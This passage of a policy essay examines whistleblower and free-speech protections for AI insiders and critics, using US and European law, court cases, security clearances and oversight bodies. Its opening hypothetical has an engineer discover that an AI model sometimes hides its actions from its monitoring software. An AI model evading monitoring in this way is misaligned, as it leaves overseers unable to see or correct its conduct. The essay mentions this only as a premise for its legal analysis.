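An invented case shows how these rules fit together. An engineer in California works for a large AI developer on a Pentagon contract. She discovers that a model sometimes hides its actions from the software that monitors it. The model's behavior breaks no law, and nothing she knows is classified. She tells her manager, a regulator, a congressional office and a reporter, and the company fires her for a security breach.

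| Law or bill | Manager | Regulator | Congressional office | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if assessing such risks is her job and the risk is catastrophic | Yes, on the same conditions, if it is a federal authority or the state Attorney General | Unclear whether this is a "federal authority" | No |
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and the manager is responsible for addressing misconduct | Only if the official oversees the contract, or works for an inspector general or law enforcement | Yes for a member or committee staff, less clear for a member's own aide | No |
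| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | No, because it covers civilian contracts | No | No | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | No, because she suspects no violation of law | No | No | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | No, if the system is purely military | No | No | No |
| S. 1792, if enacted | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and the company failed to respond | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, on the same conditions | No |

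Her best protection is the defence contractor law, which is not specific to AI. SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control among its catastrophic risks, but she would have to show that the model could harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. S. 874 would not change these answers because it does not add anyone to whom she could make a protected report, though it would help if a Pentagon official had ordered her dismissal.

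Calling an employee's conduct a "security breach" does not by itself make it legal for a company to fire her. If she reported to Congress and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have fired her anyway. It would need to identify the rule she broke and show that it fires other people who break it. Proof that she had copied thousands of unrelated files would be strong evidence, while a vague accusation made a week after she contacted Congress would be weak.

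The conversation with the reporter could ruin her case. No law in the table protects it, so the company can say it fired her for it and would have done so even if she had never gone to Congress. A court might believe this, because many companies would fire an employee for talking to a reporter. An employee who wants legal protection should therefore usually go to the protected recipients first, and speak to a lawyer before speaking to a journalist.

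A whistleblower's security clearance is another weak point. Companies that do classified work must report adverse information about cleared staff to the government, so her employer may have to pass on its own accusation, which can become an official finding that she is a security risk. Officials may suspend her clearance while they investigate, and the company can then say it let her go because she could no longer do the job. She can ask an inspector general to look into retaliation, but courts rarely review the clearance decision itself.

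Small changes to the facts would change her legal position. If the contract had required effective monitoring and the company had told the Pentagon that the monitoring worked, she could report a suspected violation of law, and the trade-secret immunity might cover confidential technical details. She might also be able to sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, which can entitle a whistleblower to part of the money recovered. If she worked for an intelligence agency's contractor, she would lose the protection of 10 U.S.C. 4701.

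### Critics without an employer

Almost all these laws restrain employers, so they give very little protection to people who have never worked for an AI company. Lux Claridge, the teacher whom police arrested for clapping, could not have used any of them, and neither could Nathan Calvin of Encode when OpenAI demanded his private messages about a bill. Even the researchers whom OpenAI fired over their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt would have difficulty, because he was neither a government official nor a manager at their company. Their internal arguments about safety might be protected if they reported a specific danger, but a general argument about industry policy probably wouldn't be.

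The laws also offer little protection against a label the state imposes. None of them lets a court remove a group from a terrorist list, reverse a visa ban or cancel a supply-chain-risk designation. S. 874 would restrain officials, but only when they ask a contractor to punish a whistleblower. The trade-secret immunity binds prosecutors as well as companies, but it covers only trade-secret charges. The EU directive goes slightly further because the reprisals it forbids include cancelling a licence or permit, which is often a public authority's decision. But it protects only people who learned about the breach through work.

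This focus on employment makes sense because whistleblower laws exist to get hidden information to people who can act on it. A resident who opposes a data center usually relies on public facts, which she doesn't need permission to share. If officials punish her for speaking, her main protection is the Constitution.

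## How courts and oversight rules can stop misuse

American officials may not punish people for lawful speech, but a critic who sues usually has to prove why an official acted. The test judges use for this works well when the official has put the real reason in writing, and badly when the evidence is secret or police can point to a minor offence. It applies only to government, so the researchers OpenAI fired could not use it against the company. Most lawsuits also come after the harm, so prevention depends heavily on rules that make misuse difficult.

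### How a critic proves retaliation

The American test comes from the case of an Ohio teacher named Doyle. In February 1971 he told a Cincinnati radio station about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. A month later the school board decided not to renew his contract. When he asked why, the superintendent sent a letter citing the radio station and obscene gestures he had made in the cafeteria. Doyle had also argued with cafeteria staff over how much food they had served him.

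The lower courts ordered the board to take him back because the phone call had played a "substantial part" in its decision. That order did not survive the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). The justices worried that a poor employee could otherwise protect his job by saying something controversial. With the detail that later cases have added, a claim now has four steps:

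1. **Protected speech.** The First Amendment must protect what the person said. It protects most political speech, but for a government employee judges also weigh the employer's interest in running an efficient service.
2. **An adverse act.** The official must have done something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking. An arrest or a dismissal is enough, but a verbal attack often isn't.
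3. **Causation.** The person must show that the speech was a motivating factor in the official's decision.
4. **The same decision.** The government still wins if it shows it would more likely than not have done the same thing without the speech.

Doyle had passed the first three steps, so the justices sent his case back for a ruling on the fourth. He lost in 1982, 11 years after he phoned the radio station, when an appeals court accepted that the board would have let him go anyway.

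The fourth step is easier for the government to meet than the matching step in most newer whistleblower laws, which require the employer to provide clear and convincing evidence. An employee of a federal contractor could therefore win under one of those laws but lose under the Constitution on the same facts.

In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A federal evaluator who warns her manager that an AI model failed a test is doing her job, so the First Amendment does not protect the warning, although it might protect an opinion article she wrote on the same subject. Ganz and Koch want whistleblower laws to cover this "duty speech" explicitly, because safety researchers routinely raise concerns as part of their work.

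The remedy also depends on who retaliated. A critic can sue a local police officer for damages under a federal civil rights law. But in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against federal officials for First Amendment retaliation. A judge can still order a federal agency to stop, as happened in the Anthropic case, but the official responsible will rarely have to pay anything.

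### When police have grounds for an arrest

Arrests are harder to challenge. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Nieves v. Bartlett* describes how Alaskan police arrested Russell Bartlett in 2014 at a winter sports festival known for heavy drinking. He had refused to talk to one officer and interrupted another who was questioning a teenager. Bartlett said the first officer told him afterwards, "[B]et you wish you would have talked to me now."

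In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled against him because the police had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to think he had committed an offence. Probable cause normally defeats a claim of retaliatory arrest, whatever the officer said or thought. The justices reasoned that officers can often properly consider speech when deciding whether to arrest someone, since a threat is evidence of danger. They also reasoned that motives are easy to allege and hard to disprove. Justice Samuel Alito later gave the example of a driver with an anti-police bumper sticker who could blame every traffic stop on the sticker.

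There is an exception for offences that police usually ignore. If officers arrest a vocal critic for jaywalking, the critic can pursue the claim with objective evidence that they don't arrest other jaywalkers. This matters to people who speak at meetings about data centers, because police rarely arrest anyone for breaking a rule about clapping or speaking time.

The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) broadened the evidence people can use to show that an arrest was retaliatory. Sylvia Gonzalez, a new councilwoman in a small Texas town, had organised a petition against the city manager. After a heated meeting, the mayor asked her to check her binder, and she found the petition there. She was later arrested for allegedly removing a government record and spent an evening in jail. Her lawyers searched ten years of county records and found 215 felony indictments under the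 same law, typically for fake identity documents and never for taking a petition. A lower court had wanted examples of people who had done the same thing and not been arrested. The justices held that this demanded too much, and that the absence of similar arrests can be evidence of retaliation.

A critic in this position needs records of how police treated other people. Darren Blanchard, the Oklahoma farmer who overran his speaking time, asked his city for such records, and the city demanded a fee of more than $17,000. A fee like that could easily block a claim, so police body-camera footage and cheap access to public records are useful to protesters.

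Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in the Bartlett case that the rule makes judges ignore direct evidence of motive unless the critic first finds similar people who weren't arrested. She had a point, because an officer's open admission of arresting someone for their opinions is better proof of motive than any survey of old cases.

A city can also be liable for its leaders' plan to silence someone. Fane Lozman, a persistent critic of a Florida city, said its council had agreed in a private meeting to intimidate him. Police later arrested him when he refused to stop speaking at a public meeting. In *Lozman v. Riviera Beach* (2018), the Supreme Court let him sue the city even though police had probable cause for the arrest, because he alleged an official policy of retaliation. A data center opponent could use this ruling if emails showed that councillors had planned an arrest, but not if one irritated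 officer had made the decision alone.

### Pressure on banks, insurers and employers

An official may find it easier to punish a critic by pressuring the critic's bank than by acting against the critic directly. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this tactic in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurers and banks in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, after a 2018 school shooting in Florida. According to the NRA, she told them she would be less interested in pursuing their other breaches of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent letters urging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

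The justices ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not punish the group's speech by making what a company would reasonably understand as a threat. Judges consider the official's power over the company, the wording of the message and how the company reacted. The illegality of some of the NRA's insurance products did not excuse Vullo's alleged conduct.

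The ruling could help AI critics in several situations. For example, if a Treasury official cited Trump's memorandum on political violence and hinted to a bank that it should close a protest group's account, the group could sue even though the official had never contacted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the same tactic publicly and unusually bluntly when he announced that military contractors must have no dealings with Anthropic. Most such threats are made in private, and a bank that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator has no reason to tell a former customer that an official called.

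Even a group that learns of the pressure may gain little by suing. In July 2025 an appeals court dismissed the NRA's claims for damages against Vullo because earlier cases had not clearly established that her conduct was unlawful. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after the NRA's victory, the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over federal pressure on social media companies. The plaintiffs could not trace particular decisions to particular officials, since the companies had their own reasons to remove the posts.

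### Advocating violence and helping a listed group

Some critics of AI say things that would worry the police. The 1969 ruling reproduced in the National Constitution Center's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* protects most of them. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to a rally where hooded men, some of them armed, burned a cross. In a speech, he said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

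The Supreme Court struck down the law. A state may punish the advocacy of force only if the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. An essay arguing that it would be right to destroy data centers is therefore legal in the United States, but urging an angry crowd at the gates to break in now is probably a crime. Separate rules cover threats against particular people, so this ruling would not protect someone who sent an AI executive a death threat.

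American law is stricter about helping foreign terrorist organisations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against activists who wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a listed group, how to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that even peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and makes it look more legitimate. But he did not suggest that Congress could impose the same ban on support for domestic organisations.

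Cole (2013), who had argued the case for the activists, wrote that the Court "appeared to retreat dramatically" from the principles in *Brandenburg*. Nobody had shown that lessons in international law would lead to an imminent attack. Roberts had answered that the ban covers only work done for a listed group or in coordination with it. The practical problem is what counts as coordination. The activists asked how much contact would be too much, but the justices declined to answer, calling the question "entirely hypothetical".

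Suppose the government listed a European group that sabotages data centers. An American could legally publish an article defending it. But if she first sent the group a draft and it asked for changes, she might be committing a crime, and no court could tell her in advance exactly how much contact with the group was legal.

### Why judges defer and what secrecy does to a claim

Roberts also explained why judges give officials so much latitude on security. Judges don't receive daily threat briefings. Officials have to predict what dangerous people will do, often from incomplete information, and they might act too late if they waited for firm proof. He therefore gave weight to a State Department official's sworn statement that terrorist groups do not separate their charitable money from their military money. But he added that judges "do not defer to the Government's reading of the First Amendment".

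This reasoning is sound for predictions about foreign armed groups. It is much weaker in a retaliation case, where the main question is why an official acted. Judges routinely decide questions of motive in employment disputes and murder trials, and threat briefings would not help them do it better. In practice, an official's motive is hard to separate from the assessment of the threat, because the government usually argues that it acted in response to a danger. The judges who upheld the ban on Palestine Action gave officials the benefit of the doubt, as did those who upheld one of the designations of Anthropic.

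Secret evidence makes retaliation harder to challenge. Suppose the Pentagon drops an AI researcher from a project a week after she criticises it in public, and she can show that her speech was a motivating factor. The government then tells the judge in private that it would have dropped her anyway, because an informant has linked her to a foreign spy. The informant is a former colleague with a grudge, but she can't tell the judge this because she doesn't know who the informant is. The judge therefore hears only the government's side on whether it would have dropped her anyway.

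The government can also withhold evidence from everyone, including the judge, by claiming that it contains state secrets. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began when a military plane crashed in Georgia and killed several civilian engineers. Their widows sued, and the Air Force refused to produce the accident report. The Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The families obtained it about half a century later and said it contained no secrets, though it did describe poor maintenance.

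Some courts require governments to disclose at least part of their case. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that people detained as suspected terrorists must know enough about the allegations to instruct a lawyer effectively. In 2011, an American appeals court said the Treasury should have given an Oregon charity on its terrorist list an unclassified summary of the evidence, or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. The court also found that the charity would have lost anyway, so the ruling helped later targets more than it helped the charity.

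### How Europe protects leaks in the public interest

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg approaches whistleblowers differently. American judges ask why the employee suffered. The Strasbourg judges also ask whether the public needed the information badly enough to justify the leak. They set out six criteria in a Moldovan case in 2008 and refined them in *Halet v. Luxembourg* in February 2023:

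1. Did the whistleblower have another effective way to report the problem?
2. How strong was the public interest in the information?
3. Was it authentic, as far as the whistleblower could check?
4. How much harm did the disclosure do?
5. Did the whistleblower act in good faith?
6. How severe was the punishment?

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in Luxembourg. In 2012 he gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies, that helped show how little tax such companies legally paid there. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000, partly because another employee had already exposed the practice and his documents added little new information. In 2021 a panel of the European Court of Human Rights upheld the fine, but the court's Grand Chamber overturned that decision by 12 votes to 5. It held that the documents' value to public debate across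 Europe outweighed the harm to his employer and its clients.

The ruling matters for AI because it covers conduct that breaks no law. The judges said the public interest is strongest for illegal acts, weaker for acts that are legal but reprehensible, and weakest for matters that only cause serious controversy. An engineer at Google DeepMind in London who told a newspaper that managers had ignored a failed safety test could rely on the second category. She would also need to show that reporting inside the company or to a regulator would not have worked. The ruling does not protect engineers at Google's headquarters in California.

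The main weakness of a balancing test is that its outcome is hard to predict. Two sets of judges in the same court disagreed about Halet's case, and he did not finally win until more than ten years after the leak. The American rule that private employees get no protection for talking to the press is harsher but clearer.

For government secrets, the most detailed proposal is the 2013 Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information, better known as the Tshwane Principles. Experts from more than 70 countries helped develop them. The principles would let public employees and contractors report certain categories of wrongdoing, including dangers to public health and safety, even if the information is classified. They should normally report first to an internal or independent oversight body. They may go public if that body fails to act, if reporting to it would probably lead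 to retaliation or the destruction of evidence, or if there is a serious and imminent danger to life.

The whistleblower must disclose no more than is reasonably necessary and must reasonably believe that the public interest outweighs the harm. Someone who does not meet these conditions should still be able to argue in court that the disclosure did more good than harm. Daniel Hale, the drone analyst, did not have this defence, and neither would an engineer who learned in a classified briefing that an AI model could shut down hospitals.

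The Tshwane Principles are not binding. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly endorsed them, but the United States has not adopted them. They also leave the hardest judgement to one employee, who may see only part of the file. Even so, they show that a state could protect urgent warnings without allowing people to publish whatever they like.

### How long the main cases took

A good legal test helps little if the court rules too late. The table shows the time between each measure and the first court order that ended or suspended it.

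| Measure | Start | First court relief | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened detention of Imran Ahmed | 23 December 2025 | 25 December 2025 | 2 days |
| Detention of Mohsen Mahdawi | 14 April 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 16 days |
| Exclusion of Anthropic under section 3252 | 27 February 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 27 days |
| Detention of Rümeysa Öztürk | 25 March 2025 | 9 May 2025 | 45 days |
| Detention of Mahmoud Khalil | 8 March 2025 | 20 June 2025 | 104 days |
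| Loss of Mark Zaid's security clearance | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months |
| Exclusion of Anthropic under section 4713 | 4 March 2026 | None by 18 November 2026 | More than 8 months |
| British ban on Palestine Action | 5 July 2025 | None by 3 December 2026 | Almost 17 months |
| British ban on the People's Mujahedin | March 2001 | November 2007 | 6 years 8 months |

In all the fast cases, a judge could act before deciding the whole dispute. Ammori won a judgment against the Palestine Action ban after seven months, but the ban stayed in force during the appeal, so she got no practical relief. These cases were also famous and had excellent lawyers, so an unknown researcher would probably wait longer. Fast relief doesn't always last, since higher courts later ruled against both Mahdawi and Khalil.

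Legislators could shorten the delay by making temporary relief easier to get. Ganz and Koch propose that a whistleblower should receive it after showing reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred, and that an appeal should not suspend it. An employer might then have to keep paying someone who eventually loses the case. That seems fair, because otherwise an honest employee could run out of money before trial.

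### Narrower definitions, written reasons and expiry dates

Vague definitions let officials treat protest as terrorism, and the most direct remedy is to exclude protest from the definition. Australian law excludes advocacy, protest, dissent and industrial action unless the person intends to kill or seriously injure someone, endanger life or create a serious risk to public health or safety. Canada has a narrower exclusion for protests that disrupt essential services. Under the Australian wording, campaigners who smashed machinery without meaning to endanger anyone could argue that they were ordinary criminals rather than terrorists, which they could not do under British law.

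The best evidence that exclusions work comes from *Humanitarian Law Project*. Congress had written that people who act "entirely independently" of a listed group are not working under its direction, and the justices relied on those words to read the rest of the law narrowly as well. However, an exclusion does little to stop an analyst from recording protests in an intelligence file, because the analyst isn't applying the definition of terrorism. An exclusion can also exempt some serious sabotage, which prosecutors would then have to charge as criminal damage.

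Officials can also invent a justification once someone sues, and requiring them to give written reasons when they act makes this harder. Doyle could prove as much as he did only because the superintendent had mentioned the radio station in a letter. The European Union must give reasons when it puts a group on its terrorist list. Its courts annulled the listing of the People's Mujahedin in December 2006, partly because the EU had given no reasons, and EU governments removed the group in January 2009 after losing twice more in court. This is good evidence that the duty can work, though it took several years.

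Giving written reasons takes time. Just Security reports that State Department staff spend hundreds and sometimes thousands of hours on the file for a single foreign terrorist listing. They must also consult two other departments, and Congress gets seven days' notice. State governors have recently used similar labels against a domestic civil rights organisation, apparently with no comparable process. A careful official can still write down a respectable reason and hide the real one, but the target can then try to disprove the false reason. A record made at the time also makes it harder for the government to change its story later, as it did in the Anthropic case.

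Labels also tend to remain after the facts behind them have changed, because ministers don't want to be responsible for taking a group off a terrorist list. In Australia, a listing expires after three years unless the government makes a new one. American listings of foreign groups used to expire after two years, but in 2004 Congress replaced expiry with a review every five years. British bans have no expiry date. In 2013, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws reported that, by the Home Office's own assessment, as many as 14 banned groups no longer met the legal test.

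An expiry date means officials must justify the label again, which is easy to do if the threat is still real. Renewal can easily become a formality, since a busy minister may renew a list without reading it. Three years is also far too long for a protest movement whose donors leave in the first month. A six-month limit, with a new vote on each group separately, would be more useful for labels on domestic groups.

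### Lawyers who can see the secret file

When the target cannot see the evidence, an independent lawyer with a security clearance can read the closed file and test it on the target's behalf. Britain began using these lawyers, called special advocates, in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised its secret deportation hearings. Canada adopted a similar system in 2008. The next year, a Canadian judge quashed the security certificate against Hassan Almrei, a Syrian refugee whom the authorities had held for more than seven years as a suspected terrorist. Special advocates had challenged the secret sources, and the judge found that the government had not been candid about those sources.

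Special advocates are probably the best available answer to secret evidence, but they are a poor substitute for a normal hearing. Once they have read the file, they can't discuss it with the person they represent without permission. If the file claims that this person met a foreign agent in Vienna on a certain date, they can't ask her where she was. The European rule on minimum disclosure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

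American courts have no general system of this kind and usually rely on the judge alone to spot the weaknesses. The government may also be able to revoke a private lawyer's clearance, as President Trump tried to do to Zaid, who represents whistleblowers. A workable American version would need a panel of advocates whom only a court could dismiss.

### Inspectors general and legislators

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American government agencies, can demand internal files. This is valuable because critics often don't know that an agency has acted against them. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general published a review of FBI investigations of Greenpeace, antiwar activists, an animal rights group and others. He found no policy of choosing targets for their opinions, but agents had opened some cases on weak evidence and had classified nonviolent civil disobedience as "Acts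 of Terrorism". The FBI's leaders had also given Congress a false explanation of why an agent attended an antiwar rally in Pittsburgh.

No outsider could have discovered this alone. But the truth came out almost eight years after the 2002 rally, and an inspector general can only recommend changes. The office is also easier to weaken than a court. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Contractors' employees who report retaliation depend on these offices, so the dismissals also weakened the protection Congress had given them.

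Elected legislators are harder for a president to remove, and they can receive secrets that a newspaper can't. A 1998 law lets intelligence employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees of Congress. They must first take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The agency head then has seven days to forward it to the committees.

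In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to report that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back. It reached Congress only because the inspector general told Congress that it existed, and only after the dispute became public, about six weeks after the officer had filed it. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and Trump later dismissed the inspector general.

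An engineer who learned of a dangerous AI model through classified testing might use the same route to Congress if an intelligence agency had run the tests. She would have to trust the legislators who received her report. In 2026 Tom Cotton, who had asked for an investigation of data center opponents, chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Congress could make the route more dependable by letting whistleblowers go directly to both parties' senior members on the committee, and by giving those members cleared staff who understand AI. But more people would then know the secret, and a member could leak it for political advantage.

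### Independent advice for insiders

Most of these protections fail if an insider makes a mistake at the start, such as talking to a reporter before going to a regulator. A company lawyer can't advise her impartially, and she may be unable to afford a private specialist once she has lost her job. The EU's whistleblower directive requires member states to offer free, independent advice. In the Netherlands, a public body called the House for Whistleblowers has advised employees since 2016 and can investigate their complaints, but by late 2017 it had not completed any investigations.

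American insiders depend on charities for this help. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, puts them in touch with specialised lawyers, many of whom work for free, and offers grants towards their defence. Its Third Opinion service lets employees anonymously ask an independent technical expert questions without revealing confidential information. An engineer could use it to find out whether she has misread a test before she accuses anyone, and if she is right, she could approach a regulator with more confidence.

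The initiative has published no evidence of how often this changes the outcome, and anonymous users are hard to follow up with. Donors who dislike AI companies could make the advice look partisan. Classified information is a bigger obstacle, because a whistleblower can't lawfully discuss it even with her own lawyer unless the lawyer has the necessary clearance and the government's permission. A public defender's office with cleared lawyers and its own budget could fill that gap, provided the agencies it acts against had no control over its lawyers or its budget.
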